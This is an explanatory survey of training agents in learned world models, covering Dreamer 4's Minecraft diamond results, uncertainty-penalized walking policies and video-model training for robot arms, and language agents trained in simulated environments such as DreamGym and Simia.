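The compression network, or tokenizer, reduces a frame from 691,200 color values to 8,192 numbers. During training, it reconstructs frames with up to 90% of the image patches hidden. Hafner and colleagues found that this made the objects in generated video more consistent in space.

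The world model is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. To create a training example, Hafner and colleagues mix a real compressed frame x₁ with noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

The mixture ranges from pure noise at τ = 0 to the clean frame x₁ at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions, and learns to recover x₁.

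Dreamer 4 generates each frame in four passes through its network, while typical diffusion models need 64 or more, which is slow when a policy needs a huge number of frames to practise on. Dreamer 4's network also receives the size of the step from noise towards the clean frame, and learns to make one large step produce the same result as two steps of half the size.

Dreamer 4 limits compounding error in two further ways. It predicts the clean frame directly, whereas many diffusion models predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame, and small errors in those predictions can build up over a long video. It also adds a little noise to the past frames it has generated, which makes it less sensitive to their flaws.

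Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of these choices with a score that compares generated videos with real ones, where lower is better. A standard diffusion model scored 306 and generated 0.8 frames per second on one graphics processor. Cutting its passes from 64 to 4 raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but worsened the score to 875. Training it to take large steps improved the score to 329. With all the changes, including a more efficient network, the model scored 57 and generated 21.4 frames per second, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

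### Adding a policy and a reward model

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues give the network an extra input that specifies one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a stone pickaxe. They add a policy head, a small network that predicts the player's action from the world model's internal features. They also add a reward head, trained with logged events as labels, that predicts whether the task has just succeeded. For example, the reward for the iron ore task is 1 at the moment a player mined iron ore in the log.

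The task label could easily bias the world model's predictions. Recordings that match the task "mine a diamond" usually contain a diamond, so a model with access to the label could learn to predict diamonds whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by stopping information from flowing from the task label to the predicted frames, so the task can affect the imagined game only through the agent's actions.

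The policy copies only sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks, while the world model learns from sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, which include more failures and aimless play. Hafner and colleagues say this avoids overly optimistic predictions.

### Practising on imagined rollouts

In the third phase, the world model stays fixed. Training starts from a recorded stretch of play, which the current policy continues inside the world model, one imagined frame at a time. The reward head predicts the reward at each step, and a new value head estimates the reward still to come. Hafner and colleagues describe this as on-policy reinforcement learning inside the world model, but they still call the method offline because the agent never interacts with the game.

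The value head learns from a target called the λ-return, which combines predicted rewards with value estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ₊₁ is the value estimate for the next state. The factor cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and γ is 0.997. Training computes the returns backwards from the last step of the rollout, where R is the value estimate. The symbols follow the Dreamer papers, except that they write vₜ in place of vₜ₊₁. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the next state's value.

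The setting λ determines how much the target relies on the value estimates along the way. Suppose an imagined warehouse trip ends with a delivery on its second step, but the value head had rated the state just before the delivery at only 0.6. The second step's return is 1. With λ = 0.95, the first step's return is

0.997 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.977

The λ-return would be 0.598 with λ = 0, which repeats most of the value head's error, and 0.997 with λ = 1, which leaves out the value head's estimate. Like the long rollouts in NEUBAY, a high λ makes the return depend more on the model's predicted rewards and less on the value estimates at intermediate steps.

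To update the policy, training compares each return with the value head's own estimate for that state. The difference is called the advantage:

Aₜ = Rₜ − vₜ

If the value head had rated the start of the trip at 0.7, the first action's advantage is 0.277, meaning that the trip went better than expected. Dreamer 4 uses an objective called PMPO, which considers only whether the advantage is positive or negative. It puts the imagined steps with an advantage of zero or more in a set D⁺ and the rest in a set D⁻, and then minimizes

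loss = (1 − α) × average of ln π(a|s) over D⁻ − α × average of ln π(a|s) over D⁺ + β × average of KL[π ‖ π_prior] over all steps

π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave the action it took. Minimizing the loss makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. Setting α to 0.5 gives the two sets equal weight, even if one is much larger. The last term, weighted by β = 0.3, measures how far the policy has moved from π_prior, a frozen copy of the policy that learned to imitate players.

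Ignoring the size of the advantage lets one policy learn 20 tasks without rescaling their rewards. It may also partly protect against model errors. If the reward head wrongly predicted a reward of 10, the action just before it would get no more weight than an action that earned a real reward of 1. But the false reward would still raise the returns of earlier steps, and the value head would learn to include it in its predictions, so the policy could learn to choose actions that lead to it.

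### What still ties the policy to the recordings

Dreamer 4 has no ensemble and no uncertainty penalty, so nothing in its training directly detects when the world model is wrong. Other parts of the method keep the policy close to the recorded play.

Every imagined rollout begins with real frames from the recordings, so the policy starts from a situation that a player reached but can then do things that no player did. Dreamer 4 starts only one rollout from each recorded stretch, whereas earlier versions started several, so the policy practices in a wider variety of situations.

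The rewards also come from the recordings. The policy can practise mining iron ore because the event log records examples of success, but it would get no reward for an achievement missing from the log. On the project's web page, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say that the reward model also recognizes success correctly in imagined scenes, but they don't give an error rate.

The strongest direct limit on the policy is the divergence term. Suppose the cloned policy turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the new policy turns right 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76, which adds 0.53 to the loss at that step. If players turned right so rarely that the cloned policy does so with probability 0.001, the same new policy adds 1.77 to the loss.

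This penalty depends on how unusual an action was among the players, not on whether the world model predicts its result correctly. It therefore discourages an unusual action even when the model is right about it, and allows a common action where the model is wrong. BRAC uses the same kind of penalty without a world model. Jackson and colleagues' mixture of MOPO and ReBRAC combines the penalty with a world model, as Dreamer 4 does.

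### The diamond test

Hafner and colleagues tested the trained agents in the real game. Each agent played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, starting with no items in a newly generated world. It saw only the screen and controlled the game with the mouse and keyboard. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions, to find a diamond under these conditions.

Dreamer 3 had an easier interface. It saw smaller images, but it also received a list of its items and could craft an item with a single command. Dreamer 4 had to open the crafting menu and move the items with the mouse. These differences would make the two agents' results hard to compare even if their training data had been the same.

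The comparison agents all learned by copying actions. VPT trained on 270,000 hours of web video, using another network's predictions of the players' actions. The others trained on the same 2,541 hours as Dreamer 4 but started from different networks: an untrained one, Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, or Dreamer 4's own world model. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

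| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, untrained network | 97.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

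Dreamer 4 was the only agent to find diamonds, but it did so in only 7 of the 1,000 episodes. With so few successes, its true rate could be from about 0.3% to 1.4%. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 290 episodes and found a diamond in about one in 41 of those episodes.

The agent also had help with planning. During the test, it took each subtask from a fixed list of 25 that Hafner and colleagues had written, from mining 10 logs to crafting an iron pickaxe and finally mining diamonds. VPT was the only agent in the table that didn't use the list.

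When Hafner and colleagues cloned a policy from the world model without any task input, it made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 0.1%. The version given the list made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 16.9%.

Dreamer 4 probably needs such a list because its discount factor shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a reward 10 seconds away keeps 55% of its value, but one a minute away keeps less than 3%. A diamond 20 minutes away has practically no effect on what the agent does now. Dreamer 4 learned to carry out the subtasks, but people specified their order.

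The list also affects the comparison with VPT, which had no task input. A fairer comparison is with the policy that Hafner and colleagues trained by behavioral cloning, starting from an untrained network and without task input. That policy made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes, while VPT never did, even though VPT learned from about 100 times as many hours of video. In earlier work by OpenAI, VPT did find diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of online practice in the game.

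### What imagination training added

Comparing the last two rows of the table isolates the effect of practising in the world model. Both agents share a world model, data and task list, and differ only in that Dreamer 4's policy went through the third phase of training.

The extra training made no real difference for the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained in nearly every episode. Among the later items, it raised the success rate from 27.8% to 39.5% for iron ingots and from 16.9% to 29.0% for iron pickaxes. Random variation among 1,000 test worlds would typically shift the pickaxe difference by only about 2 percentage points, so the 12.1-point gain is too large to be luck in the test.

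The evidence is weaker for diamonds. If the two agents were equally good, the chance that Dreamer 4 would find all seven diamonds would be 1 in 128. That makes a real improvement likely, but the evidence consists of very few successes. Hafner and colleagues also don't report results from repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much these rates would vary between runs.

The policy also became faster. In successful episodes, the average time to an iron pickaxe fell from 17.0 minutes to 13.3, and the time to a stone pickaxe from 8.9 to 6.7. Discounted rewards make a quick success worth more than a slow one, whereas copying players does not train a policy to be faster than they are.

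Much of the final performance came from the first phase, though. Cloning produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes when it started from an untrained network, and in 16.9% when it started from the world model. Learning to predict the video therefore added 16.3 percentage points, and practice in imagination then added another 12.1. The world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3, which had learned from far more data.

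Hafner and colleagues don't report a run without the divergence term, so their results can't show how much staying near the cloned policy mattered. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber or Kidambi and colleagues, they also don't compare the model's predicted success rates with those in the real game. The gains in the game show that the practice helped overall, but the policy may still have learned habits that work only in the model.

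### How accurate is the world model?

Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player received a starting image and one of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat or using a furnace, and tried to complete it with mouse and keyboard while the model generated the game. They repeated this with other world models trained on Minecraft.

| World model | Frames it can look back on | Frames per second | Tasks completed |
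|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 second | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 seconds | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 seconds | about 5 (estimate) | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 21 | 14 of 16 |

The large Oasis model handled simple actions such as opening a door. But after the player placed a few blocks of a wall, the model filled in large structures the player had never built. Such a model would be a poor environment for training a policy, since it would reward the policy for work the policy hadn't done.

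Dreamer 4's world model avoided this mistake but made others. Inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which matters in a task that depends on crafting. The model's context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so if the player walks away from a furnace and returns 15 seconds later, the model has no record of where the furnace was. Hafner and colleagues describe the model as far from a full copy of the game.

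This test is also less demanding of the model than reinforcement learning is. The player attempted an ordinary task in an ordinary way, so the result shows that the model responds well to sensible play, but not how it would respond to a policy that had learned to exploit it.

### Learning from video without recorded actions

The world model needs far fewer hours of recorded actions than of video. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only some of those hours. They then measured how closely each version's predictions matched the real video over the next 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. On their scale, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them.

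With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 75% on a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%. The model seems to learn how the game looks and behaves from the video alone, and needs the actions mainly to learn what each key and mouse movement does.

Hafner and colleagues also tested whether this knowledge carries over to new places. Besides its normal world, Minecraft has the Nether, a dimension full of lava and red blocks, and the End, a dimension with black towers. They trained a model on video from all three but included actions only for the normal world. In the Nether and the End, the model reached 76% on pixel accuracy and 80% on image structure.

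The model still needed video of these places. When Hafner and colleagues left out the Nether videos, its predictions there were poor. It could apply what it had learned about the controls to places that appeared only in video without recorded actions, but it couldn't predict what an unseen place was like. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore use such video to widen the model's coverage, as long as it shows the relevant situations.

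### Reproductions and later work in 2026

Several groups have since reproduced parts of Dreamer 4, mostly the world model. *OpenDreamer* (2026), an article by the software consultancy Noqta, describes the most detailed reproduction. Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu released this reproduction, also called OpenDreamer, on July 20, 2026, with code for training the tokenizer and the world model on Minecraft video. By July 25, they had not released the code for cloning a policy or for reinforcement learning. Their work supports the claim that others can build such a world model, but it doesn't test the diamond result.

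The developers of *Dreamer-MC*, another open version of the Minecraft world model, published only the code for running it. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers all the phases, including PMPO training on imagined rollouts, but on a much simpler task, catching a ball in a cup.

Hansen and Wang state in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* that the model in their hallucination study follows Dreamer 4's architecture and two-stage training, though it has less than a fifth as many parameters. They attributed the hallucinations to poor data coverage, so a Minecraft model would probably be least reliable in situations that few players recorded.

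An experiment with Dreamer 3 suggests that an adequate world model may not be enough to train a policy. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examined agents that had learned four tasks in a row and could no longer perform one of the earlier ones. The researchers froze the world model and tried to reteach the policy the lost task using only imagined rollouts. Dreamer 3's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, even after 20,000 updates. A policy trained instead to imitate its own graded rollouts relearned the task in all three runs, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates.

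Both methods used the same world model and started from the same recorded states, so the failures must have come from the reinforcement learning. The experiment was small, and Dreamer 4 uses a different objective. But Dreamer 4's policy also starts as a copy of successful players, and a divergence term keeps it close to that copy. The experiment makes it more plausible that this copying is important to Dreamer 4's success, and a run without the divergence term could test this directly.

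Hafner and colleagues suggest several next steps for Dreamer 4, including training on general internet video and giving the agent a longer memory. They also propose adding small amounts of real experience to correct the agent's mistakes. That would probably help most where recordings are scarce, but the agent would no longer be learning from fixed data alone.

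## Do policies trained in a learned model work on real robots?

Policies trained in a learned model have worked on several real robots, often doing better than the policies they started from or the ones that collected the data. The tests are much smaller than the simulated benchmarks, with a handful of tasks and sometimes only 20 or 30 trials of each. The robot studies follow two approaches. One trains a walking policy in a small model of the robot's joints and speeds, much as MOPO does. The other improves a robot arm's policy inside a model that generates video, which is closer to Dreamer 4.

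Real robots pose difficulties that D4RL mostly leaves out. Their sensors are noisy and don't measure everything that determines the next movement. People also try to keep an expensive robot from falling, so its logged data may contain few of the failures that a world model needs to predict.

### RWM-U, a world model for walking robots

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Each policy has to match a commanded speed and direction. The researchers wrote the reward as a formula that increases when the robot follows the command and decreases when it tilts, moves jerkily or makes unwanted contact.

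Their world model, RWM-U, predicts 45 numbers for ANYmal D, including its speed, its tilt and the position of each joint. It builds a rollout one step at a time:

1. A recurrent network reads the last 32 observations and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds.
2. Five small networks on top of it each predict a mean and a spread for the next observation.
3. The average of the five means becomes the next observation, and the variance among the means becomes the uncertainty u.
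4. The predicted observation joins the history, the oldest one drops out, and the process repeats.

To limit compounding error, Li and colleagues train the model on eight-step rollouts and count the error at every step.

Suppose the five networks predict forward speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 meters per second. The variance is 0.004. If the imagined robot then reaches an unfamiliar position and the predictions become 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, the variance rises to 0.16 and the penalty becomes 40 times as large. All five networks read the same averaged history, so u measures their disagreement about the next step, not the distance between five separate imagined walks. Even so, when Li and colleagues plotted u along a rollout for ANYmal D, it rose with the model's real error.

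Unlike MOPO's original penalty, u leaves out the spread that each network predicts, so randomness alone doesn't cost the policy any reward.

### Training with MOPO-PPO

Li and colleagues trained the policy with a method they call MOPO-PPO. It combines MOPO's penalized reward, r − λu, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. In every round, 4,096 imagined robots start from recorded observations and follow the current policy for 100 steps, or two seconds. PPO then updates the policy on those steps.

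The 2,500 rounds add up to about a billion imagined steps, equivalent to 237 days of walking. Li and colleagues collected about an hour of real data.

The first comparison was in simulation, using data from untrained, partly trained and fully trained policies, and a mixture from different stages of training. MBPO and MOPO trained the policy with SAC, while MBPO-PPO and MOPO-PPO used PPO. Only MOPO and MOPO-PPO had the penalty. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the SAC methods and the model-free method CQL were competitive. On the walking tasks, these three methods did much worse, and policies trained without a penalty often fell or collided with things. MOPO-PPO did best overall, so walking seems to have needed both the penalty and PPO.

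Performance depended heavily on the penalty weight, λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but walked badly or not at all outside it. With λ at 2 or above, they mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 worked well. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on the physical robots with weights of 0.2, 1 and 2.

### What happened on the real robot

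For the main hardware test, Li and colleagues trained on four mixtures of simulated and real data, each with a million recorded steps. The simulated data came from training a walking policy online in a simulator with heavily randomized conditions. For the real data, they ran that policy on ANYmal D inside a rectangular safety zone and gave it random speed commands. The scores below are normalized.

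| Training data or comparison policy | Score on the real ANYmal D |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the real data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained online in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture clearly beat the policy that collected the data. It also scored slightly higher than a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, but that policy had no real data. With simulated data alone, the offline policy scored 0.82 and the online one 0.88. The advantage over the online policy therefore probably comes more from the hour of real data than from the offline method.

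Scores dropped when real steps made up 40% or more of the data. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to too few falls and other risky moments in the real walks. But the total stayed at a million steps, so each added real step replaced a simulated one, and the drop may come from losing varied simulated data. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since the mixtures contain up to 600,000 real steps but the appendix reports collecting about 200,000.

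The paper doesn't report how many test walks produced these scores. For the humanoid, it includes pictures and videos of the policies at work but no hardware scores.

RWM-U never received data from the new policies' walks on the real robot, so the result is fully offline with respect to that robot. Li and colleagues believe this is the first time offline training with an uncertainty penalty has produced policies for full-scale tasks on a physical robot. The fixed dataset came largely from an agent learning online in a simulator, like the "medium-replay" data in D4RL.

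### Practising inside generated video

A robot can walk across a flat floor using only its joint positions and speeds, but a robot arm needs camera images to find an eggplant and put it in a basket. Many developers control such arms with a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These policies usually learn by copying human demonstrations, which seldom include a mistake and the recovery from it. Practice in a video world model could supply that experience.

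Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, and Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, both do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy algorithm. From one starting image, the current policy makes a group of eight imagined attempts, each of which earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The advantage of each attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

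If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.6 for the successes and −0.5 for the failures. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A group in which every attempt has the same result provides no training signal, so both methods discard it. GRPO needs many attempts from exactly the same starting point, which is easy to arrange in a model but hard with real objects.

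GRPO has no value network, so it avoids the untrained values that caused Sims and colleagues' edge-of-reach problem. But neither system has an uncertainty penalty or the divergence term that keeps Dreamer 4's policy close to recorded play. Both systems depend heavily on the accuracy of the video and the reward.

### WMPO's peg test

Zhu and colleagues trained a robot to fit a square piece onto a stick with only 5 millimeters of clearance. They first trained a policy to imitate 200 human demonstrations, then ran it 128 times on the robot. They used the recordings to fine-tune a video model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot data. The reward came from a success classifier, which they trained on recorded attempts.

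The 128 attempts were important because they included failures. A model trained only on successful demonstrations can't predict failures reliably, so it may predict success when the policy would fail on the real robot. Even the fine-tuned model sometimes failed to predict that the square would get stuck, although Zhu and colleagues say this was rare.

In 30 real trials each, the starting policy succeeded 53% of the time and the WMPO policy 70%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learned from successes and failures in the same recordings without a world model, reached 60%. The WMPO policy succeeded in five more trials than the starting policy. If the two were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur in roughly one comparison in nine.

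The evidence from simulation is stronger. Over four tasks with 128 starting positions each, WMPO raised the average success rate from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. DPO reached 37.3% and 42.4%, respectively. GRPO without a world model reached 33.2% and 37.1% using the same number of attempts directly in the environment.

In the hardware test, all the real attempts used to train the world model came from the starting policy, so the reinforcement learning itself was offline with respect to the robot.

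### World-Gymnast's drawers and eggplants

Sharma and colleagues used a video model trained on Open X-Embodiment, without fine-tuning it on their own policy's attempts. The policy practised in this model for up to 40 steps at a time, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, judged whether each imagined attempt had succeeded. The practice tasks didn't include the four test tasks.

The tests used AutoEval, a public facility that automatically runs and scores policies on real robot arms. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The table gives success rates in percent.

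| Task | Starting policy | Copying imagined successes | Training in a conventional simulator | Training in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

Training in the world model raised the average success rate across the four tasks from 28.5% to 67.5%. The gains on the eggplant tasks are far too large to be due to chance.

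To see how much the reinforcement learning contributed, Sharma and colleagues also ran the starting policy in the same world model for the same number of steps. They kept the attempts that a vision-language model labeled successful and trained the policy to copy them, along with the original demonstrations. This barely changed the average, so the imagined data alone doesn't explain the improvement, which probably came from updating the policy and letting it try again.

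Training in the conventional simulator gave worse results on three of the four tasks, even though the simulator contained digital copies of the test scenes. This comparison is less controlled because the two training runs differed in their rewards as well as their environments. Full successes were so rare in the simulator that Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress there.

In the main test, the world model was trained only on fixed data. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained the policy further in the unchanged world model, starting from the first camera image of a test scene and using no new real actions. The policy's success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at other tasks.

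### Results that include new real trials

Sharma and colleagues also tested a version that is not offline. They saved about 100 real attempts per task from the evaluations, trained the world model further on them, and then had the policy practise in the updated model. The policy then closed the drawer 95% of the time. Practice from a single image had already reached 100% on that task, so the result doesn't show that the additional real attempts were necessary.

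*VLAW* (2026) makes this alternation its standard procedure, using real attempts to improve the world model and the world model to improve the policy. It reports consistent gains in five categories of tasks involving a lot of physical contact. Zhu and colleagues tried alternation only in simulation, on a block-stacking task, where the success rate kept rising as they added another 128 attempts from each improved policy.

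The terminology can hide this difference. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as on-policy, while *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) calls a similar procedure offline. Both terms fit training in a fixed model. But once researchers retrain the model on the improved policy's real attempts, "offline" no longer describes the whole process, even if nearly all the practice is imagined.

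### Agreement with the simulated benchmarks

The robot results agree with the benchmarks most closely on data coverage. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, varied data from all stages of training gave some of the best policies, and MBPO and MOPO also did well on D4RL's mixed datasets. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found that data coverage also matters for video models in a simulated set of object-handling tasks. A world model with no training on those tasks made the least accurate predictions, and training a policy in it raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points. With more accurate models, the gain grew to 13.8 and then 33.4 points.

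Results from benchmarks and legged robots are less consistent about which algorithm to use. MOPO's original combination of a penalty and SAC scores reasonably well on D4RL's running robots but did poorly on Li and colleagues' more realistic walking tasks. They argue that standard benchmark results don't carry over directly to legged robots, where PPO has been more dependable in practice. A method's rank on D4RL is therefore a weak guide to how well it will control a real robot.

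The video-model results also make it unclear how much pessimism is needed. WMPO and World-Gymnast improved their policies without any, whereas RWM-U's policies failed when the pessimism penalty was too small. One likely reason is that the robot arms started with policies that already worked some of the time, while MOPO-PPO had to train a walking policy from scratch. The arm policies may have had less need to explore situations where the model was wrong.

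Success in a learned model can also predict real-world success better than Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment suggests. In *WEVO* (2026), success rates in a video world model and on the real robot rose together during training, while success rates in a conventional simulator stayed nearly level on two of the three tasks and fell sharply on the third. The world model had learned from real attempts, and the policy then trained in it without further use of the robot. The best of the resulting policies averaged 75% success on the real robot across the three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

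Trials on this scale can confirm a large improvement, such as World-Gymnast's on the eggplant tasks, but they can't reproduce the finer rankings in the benchmark tables. With 30 trials and a true success rate of 70%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about 8 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between many methods on D4RL.

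## Can language agents be trained in environments simulated by a model?

A language agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software, such as by clicking through a shop's website or typing commands into a terminal. Several groups have trained such agents by reinforcement learning while another language model simulated the software's responses. The agents improved on benchmarks that run actual software, and some did better than agents trained on the actual software. But the simulating models had already learned a lot about websites and software from their training text, so their fixed dataset is harder to identify than when a world model is learned from a robot's log.

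### A language model in place of the software

Suppose an agent has to buy a red kettle for under $30 from an online shop. The state is the text of the current page and the history so far, and the actions are searches and clicks. After each action, the simulator writes the next page:

predicted reply = f(instructions, earlier actions and replies, current action)

The agent reads the page and acts again until it buys something or runs out of steps. It earns a reward of 1 for buying the right kettle and 0 otherwise, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO updates it on these imagined rollouts. A robot can be trained in a world model by the same procedure, with joint positions or video in place of text. In this research, the "real environment" is often the benchmark's own program, such as a working copy of a shop, rather than a live website.

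Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning without a simulated environment. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for example, the model may answer a math problem, and a program then compares its answer with a stored one. The training data are on-policy because the current model wrote the answers, but the problems and stored answers are fixed. Nothing replies to the model while it works, so only the checker can introduce an error, whereas one false page in the simulated shop can affect every later step.

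*RLVR-World* (2025) trains the world model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). World models usually learn to assign a high probability to recorded outcomes, which doesn't always produce the most useful predictions. Here, the world model generates predictions and learns from a score that directly measures their quality. A developer could do this using only recorded outcomes, so the world model can also learn from its own outputs without new real data.

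### DreamGym learns a simulator from recorded runs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, introduced a system called DreamGym. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebArena, which has working copies of shops, forums and other websites. They built a simulator for each benchmark in three steps:

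1. They gathered recorded runs of the benchmark, 3,600 for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. The runs came from human or expert demonstrations, capable agents and random policies.
2. A strong language model wrote an explanation of why each recorded action led to the next state.
3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to produce the explanation and then the next state.

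The simulator generates short lists of page elements instead of full web pages. Its input includes the task, the history and the most similar steps from a buffer. The buffer starts with recorded runs and grows as the agent produces simulated ones. At the end of a rollout, the simulator labels the agent's attempt as a success or failure.

The simulator also generates new tasks by varying existing ones. It favors tasks on which the agent's rewards have the highest variance, so the agent practises mostly on tasks that it solves about half the time. If four of eight attempts succeed, the variance is 0.25. If one succeeds, it is 0.11, and if all have the same result, it is 0.

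The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three small language models used as the agent. The second column counts only the real steps used to train the agent.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded runs | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
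| GRPO in DreamGym, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

On WebShop, training in the simulator worked about as well as training in the real environment. Chen and colleagues also describe the ALFWorld results as on par, but DreamGym scored lower there than real training for all three agents, and did so again when they were trained with PPO. Its ALFWorld average was also slightly below that of plain imitation.

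The WebArena comparison is less informative because training in the real environment went badly. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once, some runs failed to execute, and the benchmark's scoring program misjudged some tasks. DreamGym's advantage on WebArena suggests that a simulator helps when the real software is hard to train in. Chen and colleagues also claim success rates above 30% on WebArena in the paper's text, but their table lists 9.1% to 14.5% for DreamGym.

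The zero in the table excludes the real data used to train the simulators. At roughly 10 steps per run, the simulators learned from about 36,000 to 52,000 real steps, more than the imitation agents did. That much data may not be necessary, since an agent scored above 50% on WebShop with a simulator trained on 10,000 steps.

The training in the last row of the table is not offline, because the agent collected 5,000 new steps in the real environment after practising in DreamGym. On WebShop, this combination gave a better result than 80,000 real steps without the simulator.

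### Simia uses a general-purpose model as the simulator

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Simia, a system that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the software instead of training a simulator. The model's prompt contains descriptions of the tools, the format of their replies, the history and one example run. If an airline agent looks up a customer, o4-mini generates a plausible name, address and list of bookings. It also judges whether the agent completed the task.

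The main comparison between real and simulated environments used OfficeBench, which tests agents on tasks in applications such as calendars, email and spreadsheets. Language models expanded recorded runs of 76 one-application tasks into 30,000 synthetic examples, which a 7-billion-parameter agent learned to imitate. The agent then practised one-application tasks with GRPO, either in the real environment or in one simulated by o4-mini, and was tested on tasks that involve two or three applications.

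| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulated practice gave better results, but the tests were probably small. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 51 two-application tasks. If that was the set used, the results of the two kinds of practice differed by only two tasks.

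Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator helped by giving better feedback. When the agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator, o4-mini, returned a message saying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. This did not match the software's actual reply, but it identified what the agent needed to correct.

The agent may also have learned from o4-mini, a stronger model that scored 86.3% and 70.9% on the same tests. Its explanations could give the agent knowledge that the real software doesn't provide. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of practising in an imagined environment.

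The gains were smaller on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. After imitation training, practice in the simulated environment raised one agent's average score from 49.3 to 51.0 and another's from 40.1 to 42.8. The benchmark requires a simulated customer as well as tools, and Li and colleagues did not compare training in the simulated environment with training in the real one there.

### Qwen-AgentWorld trains on millions of runs

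In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) built a simulator from more than 10 million recorded runs covering web search, terminals, software engineering, other software tools, and phone, browser and desktop interfaces. The simulator first learned to predict the recorded replies, along with general text on subjects such as law and medicine. It then learned to reason before each prediction, and finally improved through reinforcement learning on its own predictions.

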